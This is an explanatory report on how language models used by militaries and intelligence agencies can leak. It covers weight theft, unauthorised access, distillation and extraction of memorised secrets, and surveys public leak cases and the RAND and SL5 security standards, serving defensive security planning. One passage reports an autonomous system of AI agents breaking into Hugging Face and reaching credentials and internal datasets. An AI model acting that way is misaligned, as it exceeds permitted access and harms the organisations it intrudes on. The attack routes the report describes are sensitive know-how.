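# Preventing and limiting leaks of large language models used for national security

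## What counts as a leak of a language model used for national security?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which word fragment is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are well-known commercial examples. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use these products, or versions of them, to summarise reports, draft plans and search policy documents, and some have built their own models. A "national-security model" is any language model that a military or intelligence body uses, whether the body bought it unchanged, adapted it or built it for the purpose.

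A language model can leak in more ways than a document can. An outsider might copy the model itself, use it on the owner's computers, train an imitation on its answers, or extract secrets from its training data. The owner can stop only some of these leaks after discovering them, and a safeguard against one often does nothing to prevent the others.

### What there is to take

*Large Language Models and International Security*, a primer by Puscas for the UN's disarmament research institute, divides the building of a model into two stages. In pre-training, developers break text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation) and train the model to predict the next one, using collections that can run to tens of trillions of tokens. In fine-tuning, they train the resulting model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as military reports. Training produces a very long list of numbers,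 called weights, which both stages adjust. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

The file containing a model's weights can be quite small. An Air Force team used models of 7 to 40 billion weights for prototypes that drafted flight-test documents, according to *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (Caballero and Jenkins, 2024). At the common size of two bytes per weight, these models take up 14 to 80 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The largest commercial models take up far more space and need racks of specialised chips to run, which would hamper a criminal group more than a state.

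Nobody can recall a copied weight file, and the reasons are mundane. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing. The weights are inert numbers that some other program has to load, and the thief chooses that program, so the owner has no dependable way to make the file expire or report where it is. An owner can make a stolen password worthless by changing it. Withdrawing or retraining the original model has no effect on the copy, which goes on working on any machine with enough memory and processing power. (All this assumes a readable copy. An encrypted file without its key is useless.)

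Most users have no direct access to the weights. They use the model through an interface, which may be a chat window or a connection that lets other software send questions and receive answers. The owner keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can log each question, refuse to answer some and close accounts.

An agency can fine-tune a model on its own information, which leaves traces of that information in the weights. It can instead use retrieval, in which software searches a library when a user asks a question and passes the relevant passages to the model along with the question. The Department of War says the version of Google's Gemini that the US military uses works with retrieval, and the department is now connecting it to a library of more than 50,000 defence policy documents. The choice matters a great deal for leaks because a retrieval system can check what each user may see, and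 its owner can delete a document from the library. Fine-tuned weights have no such permissions, and there is no dependable way to remove a single passage from them.

### Four kinds of leak

Weight theft means copying the weights without permission, and the thief may be a hacker or an employee with a login. It gives the thief more than any other kind of leak. The thief can run the model unmonitored and train it further to remove the refusals that its maker built in. They can also take their time searching for inputs on which the model errs, then try those on the original, which its owner may still rely on. If the model was built for planning, an adversary with a copy could feed it one situation after another and use its recommendations as a rough guide to what the staff using it might do. Caballero and Jenkins describe one such model, Hermes, which the Marine Corps made with the company Scale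 AI to generate hypotheses and refine courses of action.

What a leak costs the owner depends on how much of the model was secret, and often there are two owners, the company and the military. If an adversary could already rent the commercial product, stealing the model also lets it use the model privately and alter it. The company then loses more than the military, because a competitor gets the benefit of its investment for free. Some base models are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download them. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, counted open-source providers among its new suppliers for classified networks. If a thief takes a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model, only what the military added is lost.

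Unauthorised access is use of the model by people who are not entitled to it and never obtain the weights. An intruder needs only a stolen password to use the model for as long as the account stays open, and can also read any past conversations, uploaded files and retrieval library the account can reach. The conversations may be the most valuable of these to an intelligence service, because a planning officer's questions reveal what the officer is planning. The owner loses those secrets for good, but can shut the intruder out and may be able to learn from the logs what the intruder saw.

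A leak can occur within a country's own military, without a foreign intruder. DeLaCerda's *Large Language Models*, an Air Force lawyer's guide for military legal offices, points out that prosecutors and defence counsel in the same case serve in the same legal corps and must not see each other's prompts. Approving a system for sensitive data does not prevent such a leak, because someone with permission to use the network may still read what they have no need to know.

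Distillation means training a second model on the answers of a first so that the second imitates it. The copier needs an account and must ask a great many questions, but does not have to break in anywhere. The resulting model is an approximation, usually strongest on the subjects the questions covered, and it contains the original's secrets only if the answers did. The owner loses some of its lead, and closing the account does not undo the loss because the copier holds the new model's weights.

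The fourth kind of leak is the recovery of memorised secrets. Models sometimes store passages of their training data in the weights (memorisation), and a person who asks in the right way can extract them. That person may gain no new capability, only the passage itself, such as a name, a frequency or a paragraph of an intelligence report. The owner may never learn of the leak, because the question can look ordinary. DeLaCerda writes that if a developer trains a model on users' prompts, one user's input could in theory appear in an answer to another. He considers this risk smaller in practice, because much of the training happens before a model opens to users, and some companies ask for consent before training on prompts or let customers opt out.

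One kind of leak can lead to another. Someone who steals the weights can search the model for memorised passages with no limit on attempts and no log of them, and an intruder with a stolen account can use it to distil the model.

Some cases are borderline. An officer who pastes a secret into a public chatbot has leaked a document to a model, which is a breach of secrecy but not yet a leak of the model. It becomes a leak of the model if the company trains on the prompt and the model later outputs the secret. A harder case is an answer that is more sensitive than any of the information used to produce it. US rules recognise classification by combination, under which certain unclassified facts become classified once someone puts them together, and Caballero and Jenkins report that a Pentagon task force was studying how language models affect that rule. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads,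 Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* includes a security vendor's hypothetical example of a system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments. The system could tell a user which units will struggle over the next 60 days, though no single document contains that assessment. This most closely resembles unauthorised access, since the user has obtained a conclusion they had no right to, even though every permission check on the documents would have passed.

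### Where the US military runs these models

The American case is the best documented. In 2024, the military was still experimenting with generative AI in a scattered way, and some services resisted it. According to Caballero and Jenkins, the Navy advised against using commercial models for operational purposes and the Space Force temporarily banned generative tools for official work, both because of concerns about sensitive data. James Mazol, the defence department's deputy undersecretary for research, recalled that roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration took office (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

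GenAI.mil increased the scale of use. The department, which has called itself the Department of War since a 2025 presidential order, opened this portal to commercial models in December 2025, starting with Gemini. Two months later, it claimed over a million users in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By May 2026 there were 1.3 million, according to its *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, and users had set up hundreds of thousands of agents, programs in which a model carries out a chain of steps. On 31 August, when ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal, the department counted 1.7 million users among more than 3 million personnel. Mazol, citing a senior official, repeated that figure in September and put the number of near-daily users at about half a million. That same week, Graham (2026), also citing a senior official, reported a higher number in *GenAI.mil saw more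 than 2 million users in one week*. A weekly figure above the running total is hard to reconcile with Mazol's, unless the two officials counted different things. The 1.7 million figure is safer because the department published it in its own release.

All the tools on GenAI.mil are accredited at Impact Level 5. Impact Levels grade the department's cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 5 is the highest for sensitive data that is not classified (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Most of this data is "controlled unclassified information", which Military Times (2026) describes as government information that is not classified but needs specific safeguards. Typical examples are legal files, health records and personnel records. Level 6 covers secret data, and Breaking Defense calls "Level 7" a semi-official term for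 the most highly classified systems.

An Impact Level depends on the data a cloud handles, so it is an indirect guide to the security of model weights. The controls on a Level 5 cloud also protect any weight file stored there, but the level does not rise with the model's value. RAND, an American research organisation, has a separate scale for protecting weights, called Security Levels.

Classified work takes place on government networks that are separate from the public internet and open only to people with clearance. SIPR carries secret material, and JWICS carries top secret material. Special access programs further restrict a subject to a short list of approved people. Some systems are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Caballero and Jenkins reported in 2024 that the CIA had adopted a Microsoft model on such a system.

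On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on Level 6 and Level 7 networks. It gave no dates, and in September Mazol still described the spread to SIPR, JWICS and special access programs as yet to come. One commercial model, Anthropic's Claude, was already on such networks, according to BBC sources cited in Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*. Claude worked inside Maven, the data platform Palantir operates for the Pentagon, where analysts fed satellite images and drone footage to language models to identify targets and write summaries. The article also relays the Pentagon's statement that it has since stopped using Anthropic's tools, after a dispute over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

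### Three deployments and their weak points

The first deployment is a commercial assistant on an unclassified military network, such as ChatGPT Mil. The Department of War says it offers chat, files, projects and custom assistants for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and OpenAI says it runs in authorised government cloud infrastructure. The main threat to it is unauthorised access. *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, an opinion piece by Michael Aaron Cody in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that more users mean more passwords, more stored projects and more connections to other software, and that people grow careless with a tool they talk to all day. The piece doesn't measure any of this, but the number of users, 1.7 million, supports its argument. Unclassified military clouds do suffer break-ins. Hackers entered the Air Force's Cloud One in early 2026,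 though one unnamed source played down the incident in Associated Press' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026).

The other three leaks matter less to the military in this deployment. The model should have memorised few military secrets unless the supplier trains on users' prompts. Distillation and weight theft would hurt the supplier badly, but someone who wants to distil a commercial model can open a commercial account, and a thief can target the least protected copy if the military version shares its weights with the public product.

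The second deployment is a model fine-tuned on secret data inside a classified network. The May agreements cover deploying models on such networks, which could be done with retrieval alone. This example also assumes training on classified data, which the Pentagon has planned. The model has far fewer users, all with clearances, and no connection to the internet, so mass distillation from outside is close to impossible. The danger comes from insiders. A cleared user can extract a memorised passage from a programme they have no part in, and no permission check prevents this, because the passage is stored in weights that all users share. Weight theft would be less likely than on an ordinary company server but much worse, because an insider who took the file would have the model's capability, the memorised secrets and a working sample of how the agency analyses its problems.

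The third deployment is a small model on a device in the field, such as a rugged laptop with no connection. In The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, the company EdgeRunner says it develops military models that run locally without the internet. This is the company's own claim in an interview, and it does not establish how many such devices are in use. Because the weights are stored on the device, an enemy who captures it has as much time as they like to break its protections. If the device is unlocked, the enemy also gains unauthorised access to the model, which headquarters cannot cut off by closing an account. Distillation hardly matters here, since a captor who can read the weights does not need to train an imitation.

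Losing a small model gives away little capability, because comparable open-weight models are free to download, so the damage depends mainly on what the fine-tuning data contained. A unit also usually knows when it has lost a laptop, whereas a company or an agency may not know for months that someone has copied a file from its servers. The number of small models may well grow. At the September conference that Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that the department lacks computing capacity and needs models of the right size for each task. His reason was the cost of running them, but smaller models are also easier to steal because their files are smaller.

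## What do the leaks so far show?

Most of the public cases began with someone the owner had trusted or with the owner's own mistake. The cases below all concern commercial companies, which also supply most of the models the US military uses. The cases are therefore a fair guide to how a supplier might lose control of a model, but a much poorer guide to how often spies succeed in stealing one.

### Approved users who passed on the weights

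In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. The following month, as CyberScoop reported, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread quickly through torrents. A torrent has no central server to shut down, because everyone who downloads the file also passes pieces of it to others. One person proposed that Meta add the torrent link to its public code page.

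Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described the LLaMA leak as the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary model, and identified the uploader only as a member of 4chan. Judging by who had access, the most likely source is an approved user or someone who got the files from one. A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company shares models like LLaMA with researchers to get help evaluating them.

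After the leak, Meta's terms restricted only the people who chose to follow them. Stanford researchers had fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions, and they withheld the weights of their version, Alpaca, while they consulted Meta. Anyone who had downloaded the torrent could do the same work without permission. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted this irony but still favoured wide release, arguing that earlier open models had so far done far more good than harm. That early opinion concerned spam, scams and propaganda, and it has little bearing on a model that holds military secrets.

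The second case also began on 4chan, where a strong model called Miqu appeared in January 2024. VentureBeat reported that some users guessed the French company Mistral had leaked it on purpose, since Mistral was known for releasing models without any announcement. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote in a post reproduced by Dataconomy (2024) that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner recognise its own work. An owner that gave each customer a copy with a different watermark could identify whose copy had leaked, though this would not prevent copying.

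The leaked file was also quantised, meaning someone had rounded the weights to fewer digits to make the file smaller. Miqu's 70 billion weights would fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 35 gigabytes at half a byte each, a common setting. A thief may accept the slight loss of accuracy that rounding usually causes.

Calling the model old made the loss sound smaller than it was. According to The Decoder, early tests by enthusiasts mostly put Miqu level with or ahead of Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Mistral had trained Miqu from Meta's open-weight model Llama 2, so it lost only its own additions, but the test results suggest that those were very valuable.

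Mistral was in a similar position to a company that installs its model on a military network. Once the customer holds the weights, the supplier depends on the customer's staff and security, and may be unable to observe either.

### Outsiders using Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 a group of outsiders used a restricted model without holding its weights. Anthropic had announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. It is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Mozilla's technology chief said it had found 271 of them in a single version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic therefore withheld it from general release and, as Tech Brew (2026) describes, let some 40 technology firms and other institutions use it for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. The outsiders, a small group that met in a private Discord channel, said they gained access on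 the day of the announcement.

The group gained access without an elaborate attack. According to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, one member had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for an outside company. The group combined that person's access with information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a recruitment firm that works for AI companies, and guessed where the model was hosted. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the events back to a breach of an open-source tool that Mercor used. Although Anthropic had chosen its approved institutions carefully, the restriction also depended on firms further down the supply chain.

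The group told Bloomberg that it only wanted to try out unreleased models. Tom's Hardware reports that, to avoid Anthropic's notice, the group avoided questions about cybersecurity and asked for simple things such as websites. These reassuring details come largely from the group itself. A spy with the same access would have good reason to behave the same way at first, so a log without suspicious requests is weak evidence that nobody is misusing an account.

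Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence of effects on its core systems. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still end the access by closing the route. But when Bloomberg first reported the access later that month, the group was reportedly still using the model regularly, and it had used other unreleased Anthropic models before. The press reports did not establish how long the access lasted or whether anyone else had found the same route.

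The same weakness could affect a commercial assistant on a military network. The department can vet its own users, but contractors who test, host or maintain the model may have access of their own.

### Anthropic's accidental publications

A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had twice published internal material by mistake. The first time, it left nearly 3,000 unpublished items in a publicly searchable store of website content. They included images, PDFs, details of an exclusive event for chief executives and a draft blog post about Mythos, which the company had not yet announced. Fortune (2026) asked an outside reviewer to assess the material and told Anthropic about it on 26 March. The company then closed public access. Anthropic blamed "human error" in setting up the system and described the files as early drafts. The figure of 3,000 counts the items that were open to the public, not how many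 of them other people copied.

Days later, the company released a version of Claude Code, its programming assistant, with a file that let anyone reconstruct the program's source code. The Hacker News (2026) puts the code at more than 512,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files. A user noticed and published it on X. Anthropic withdrew the package promptly, but by then people had made more than 40,000 copies, according to *Inside Claude Code*, another DeepLearning.AI article. Anthropic again attributed the release to human error and said it was "not a security breach". That is fair if a breach requires an intruder, though the absence of one made no difference to how far the code spread.

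Neither mistake leaked a model. Source code determines how a program uses a model. NDTV reports that the Claude Code release exposed internal tools and unreleased features but no weights or user data. An attacker could still study such code for weak points in the software that connects the model to files and other programs.

An owner is less likely to publish weights by the same mistake. The stray Claude Code file was 60 megabytes, according to NDTV. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, more than 2,000 times as much, and somebody would probably notice that in a routine software update. The risk is higher for small models meant for field devices, because developers have to package and distribute their weights as part of ordinary work.

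### Has anyone stolen closed weights?

More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, helped to produce the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research. The 2026 edition found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of closed weights as of December 2025 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The LLaMA and Miqu leaks are consistent with this finding, since the weights seem to have got out through people who had received them with permission.

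The nearest case since then is a pair of break-ins at Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs models for more than 10,000 customers. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October 2026, after intruders had used its internal credentials to reach customer accounts. The second came on 23 and 24 October, through an outside cloud provider that hosted its development machines. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), Fireworks said on 9 November that its inquiry had found that the first break-in affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. Secrets here are the digital keys that let one program use another. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a summary of the company's notice on the Chinese site DoNews, says that unfinished model weights were affected.

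If the intruders copied those weights, this was weight theft, but not the theft of a finished, closed model from a leading laboratory. The weights belonged to customers, and some may have been adaptations of models that anyone can download. At least one customer, the software company Notion, used Fireworks to run open-weight models (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

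The intruders may have wanted access they could resell rather than the weights, and the unfinished models may simply have been within reach. Fireworks linked the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal logins to language models and resell the access while the victim pays. Greig cites investigators at Google who saw fraudulent charges of over $100,000 in a single day at some victims.

This case still matters to an agency that hires a company to fine-tune a model. During training, the sensitive dataset and the half-finished weights have to be available to the same machines, so one break-in may expose both. By default, however, Fireworks keeps no record of customers' questions and answers on several of its services, and according to 杨, the company says it has no evidence that either leaked.

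The timing also shows how long an owner can take to learn what it has lost. In its first public notice, on 9 October, Fireworks reported that the intruders had accessed secrets but said it had seen no sign that account or model data had leaked. It corrected that statement a month later, when it was still investigating.

Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing open-weight models, had a break-in in July 2026. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no evidence of tampering with the public models. OpenAI later concluded that the agents were probably its own. The disclosure does not establish that weights were stolen, but it does show that a future intruder need not be a person.

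In another case, which so far consists of allegations, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 over a recording device hidden in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data (The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room*, 2026). His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that he was charged under a recording law and not accused of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government (Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*).

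### Why nobody can calculate a rate

Approved users and contractors account for more of these cases than states do, but the count may understate the danger from states, because a leak becomes public only if somebody notices and discloses it. A person who posts weights on 4chan makes the leak public immediately. An intelligence service that copies a file has good reason to keep quiet, and the owner may never notice. An owner that does notice may prefer not to tell its customers, or a government may ask it to stay silent so that the thief does not learn of the discovery.

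A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that over several years approved users leak ten models and states steal ten. If nine of the leaks become public but only one of the thefts does, approved users will appear nine times as dangerous as states. If that one theft also stayed secret, the public evidence would look much as it did in December 2025.

Estimating how often approved users leak weights also requires knowing how many people held copies and for how long, and companies seldom publish those figures. Five leaks would be alarming if fifty people had received the weights, but not if fifty thousand had.

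Security professionals tend to assume that many cases go undetected. "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there," Randy Watt, who runs a consulting firm, told Mint. His firm sells threat assessments, and his ratio is a rule of thumb that nobody has measured. It is still more plausible than assuming that investigators catch everyone.

In September 2026 American security agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling American models on a large scale, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports. A firm that already had a model's stolen weights would have less need to copy the model through its answers, so the accusation is slight, indirect evidence that these firms didn't have them. It doesn't rule out theft by an intelligence service, which might not share a stolen model with its country's companies. A firm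 with last year's stolen weights might also still want to imitate this year's model.

The cases are more useful as proof of what can happen. The Miqu and Mythos Preview cases each took only one person with legitimate access. The public learned of both, and of LLaMA and Anthropic's two mistakes, because outsiders posted the material, spotted it or talked to a journalist. A foreign intelligence service that stole a military model would not announce it, so the owner can't count on outsiders to reveal the theft and would have to detect the copying itself.

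Armed forces also have more reason than companies to keep a loss secret, so public silence about military models is even weaker evidence of safety than silence about commercial ones. Miqu is the closest precedent for the model fine-tuned on secret data, but a cleared employee can't upload a file to 4chan from a network with no internet connection, and would face far worse consequences than the Miqu leaker did. These barriers should deter an enthusiast. They would be less effective against someone recruited by a foreign intelligence service, who would expect to carry the file out by hand and would have been paid for the risk. None of these cases resembles the capture of a field device, and military planners would probably learn more about that risk from how often units lose radios and laptops.

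## How secure must the places that hold the weights be?

The security required depends on who wants the weights. Sound passwords and a locked server room will keep out a hobbyist, but a foreign intelligence service can bribe an administrator or tamper with chips before they reach the building, and defending against that costs far more. RAND's Security Levels match the defences to the attacker, and two standards from 2026 specify what the third and fifth levels require.

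### Thirty-eight attacks and five classes of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways of stealing weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including government security officials and security staff at leading AI companies. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems. For a few, RAND relied on the testimony of several experts, because the most advanced state operations rarely become public.

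RAND sorts the attacks into nine groups. Four are fairly ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing logins, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a poorly guarded second copy of the weights. A fifth group is specific to AI and includes distillation. The others are spying on isolated networks, getting into the building, compromising a supplier, and getting inside help through bribes, extortion or a planted job candidate. The attacks range from using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device to armed break-ins and military takeover.

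Experts then scored, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each attack was for each of five classes of attacker. They assumed that the target was an average technology company with basic protection. RAND based the Security Levels on these scores. It generally put the defence against an attack in the lowest level whose attackers could carry it out, and each level includes everything in the levels below it.

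| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of all copies, outside security reviews, security staff always available |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
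| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware caps on outgoing data, encryption of the weights during use, integrity tests of staff, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervision of everyone who enters, formal verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

A layer is a defence that still holds when another has failed. If an attacker had, say, a one in ten chance of getting through any single layer, two layers would cut the chance to one in a hundred, four to one in ten thousand, and eight to one in a hundred million. These figures hold only if the layers fail independently. A system administrator may have the passwords to several layers, so extra layers reduce the risk from an insider by less than these figures.

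SL2 does not cover insiders at all, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A supplier could follow every SL2 recommendation and still suffer a leak like those in the Miqu and Mythos Preview cases. SL3 is therefore the lowest level that makes sense for a company whose model the military uses.

The evidence for the upper levels is weaker. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others called that limit unnecessary or unworkable. RAND writes that a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could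 yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

### What SL3 and SL5 require in practice

The 2024 levels were benchmarks, and RAND warned against treating them as a complete standard. It has since written one for SL3. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out 262 controls against organised crime and insiders, addressing 31 attacks that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that an organisation should be able to introduce them step by step within six to twelve months, though a company that starts with poor security may well take longer.

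RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This should help companies that already sell to the government, because federal cloud accreditation draws on the same catalogue.

The standard for SL5 exists only as a first draft, which the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, published in March 2026 after workshops with AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. It is meant to protect against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of anything public, who spend several years and up to $1 billion on a single operation. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) concentrate on the measures that take years to prepare. They want leading companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of choosing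 to.

The buildings would follow ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on rooms for highly sensitive material. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals from which a listener can recover data, so the shell has to block radio waves. The racks that hold the weights need further shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Staff enter through interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind them. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside.

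Inside the facility, the machines that hold the weights form a "weight enclave", a small network within a larger one that has no outside connection. Researchers do most of their work on the larger network. Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run in the enclave, and hardware limits how much data can leave it.

Suitable chips are harder to get. They must keep the weights secret even from the computer that houses them (a form of confidential computing), block unsigned code, and resist physical tampering. Current products fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on the computer's main processor, and makers of commercial chips don't claim to protect against physical attacks. Buyers have to request these features while engineers are still designing the chip, so a company that waits until 2028 to decide won't have them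 that year.

Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting for staff. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for government clearances, and the employer repeats the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. Only the top tier may enter the secure area without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights. Staff in the upper tiers report foreign contacts and give notice of travel, and those in the highest tier accept restrictions that continue after they leave the job.

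Vetting is the job that the task force most doubts companies can do alone. Private employers may use only the sources the law allows them, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest that classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers may be necessary. The government could also supply encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency (NSA) and admit companies to its programme of trusted chip manufacturers. Who should inspect the finished site is also unresolved. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify it, and the task force asks whether that gives much assurance compared with government accreditation.

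### What a classified site already provides

A site accredited for top secret intelligence already has several things that a company would struggle to put in place: a shielded room, a network cut off from the internet, inspections by an outside body, and staff with clearances based on government investigations. RAND lists protection equivalent to that for top secret compartmented information as one of SL5's requirements, so such a site starts much closer to SL5 than a company would. A secret-level cloud at Impact Level 6 has a smaller advantage. Thiergart and colleagues treat Level 6 as the base on which SL5 will build, so a model tuned on secret data could be held on a fully accredited system that still falls short of SL5.

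The first gap is in the hardware, because accrediting a room does not change the chips inside it. An agency that buys commercial AI chips gets the same weaknesses that companies do. Someone who altered a chip at the factory could bypass all the software protections the agency added later.

Insiders can also leak weights. A clearance is a judgement about a person's reliability, and it does not itself limit what that person can copy. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. In one case, WikiLeaks said it had obtained a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools. Like model weights, those tools worked for anyone who had the files. Unless an agency adds something like a weight enclave and a two-person rule, a trusted administrator on a classified network may be able to copy a small model in minutes.

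Updates are also a risk, because a commercial supplier trains each new version on its own machines and somebody has to bring it across the air gap. If an attacker has tampered with the weights or the accompanying software at the supplier, the agency's own staff will bring the tampered files inside. SL5 requires a separate staging area that holds incoming data for automated screening, with people reviewing anything suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening cannot reliably catch a sophisticated attacker. An agency can refuse most updates, but then it keeps an ageing model and any known flaws in the software that runs it.

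The supplier also keeps its own copy of the base model. If it stores that copy at SL2, the classified site's stronger defences protect only what the military has added.

The Department of Defense has a guide to tailoring its cybersecurity controls for AI systems, which suggests that it does not consider its standard controls sufficient for AI. System owners are supposed to use the guide from acquisition through disposal. In 2025, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of a leading AI model and defend it against a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

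RAND's security scale was not designed for a small model on a laptop in the field. RAND assumed that the weights would take up terabytes, which makes copying them slow and easier to notice, and SL5's limits on outgoing data depend on this too. That assumption fails for a 14-gigabyte model, and a captured laptop has no guards or shielded walls. Its owner can encrypt the weights and buy tamper-resistant hardware, but it is safer to leave out of the model any information that the unit could not risk exposing.

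### What developers have promised

In 2025 the leading developers made only modest written commitments to security. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 versions may not reflect the industry's current position.

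By 2026 the same companies were helping to define SL5. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for their contributions, but note that neither necessarily endorses the whole draft. Their contributions also don't show that either company meets SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at leading AI organisations does not reach SL5. The institute runs the task force, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but the companies' own security staff take part in the project and the draft itself describes SL5 as years away.

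Even a confident claim from a developer would be hard to check. RAND says that deciding which real systems meet a given level is challenging and even controversial. An outsider can verify that a company has a two-person approval policy, but can't easily learn whether an engineer has bypassed it. Anthropic's accidental publications in the spring came from lapses that RAND lists as "incorrect configuration", and the defences against those start at SL1, the lowest level. A company working on SL4 hardware can still make such mistakes, so a military customer should ask for the results of outside tests as well as the level the company claims to meet.

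### Mythos and the classified networks

On 11 June 2026, Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, raised doubts about the security of classified networks when he told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), he attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, head of the NSA and US Cyber Command. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

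Social media users turned this into a story about an AI that had hacked the NSA. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* relays a correction from Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, who had quoted Warner. Joshi said the quotation was accurate but had lost its context as it spread. The government had authorised the exercise as a red-team test, in which friendly attackers look for weaknesses for the owner to fix.

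An unnamed US official later confirmed a narrower version. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026), the official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The difference matters because an attacker who finds a vulnerability knows where to start but may still have to get past other defenses.

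It is reasonably well established that Mythos quickly found real weaknesses in highly sensitive systems, but the claim that it broke into almost all of them rests on a senator's second-hand account of a private briefing. The public also doesn't know where the testers placed the model. If they gave it an account inside a classified network, the result is a warning about insiders but provides little evidence about the air gap. If it started outside the network and got in, the implications would be far worse.

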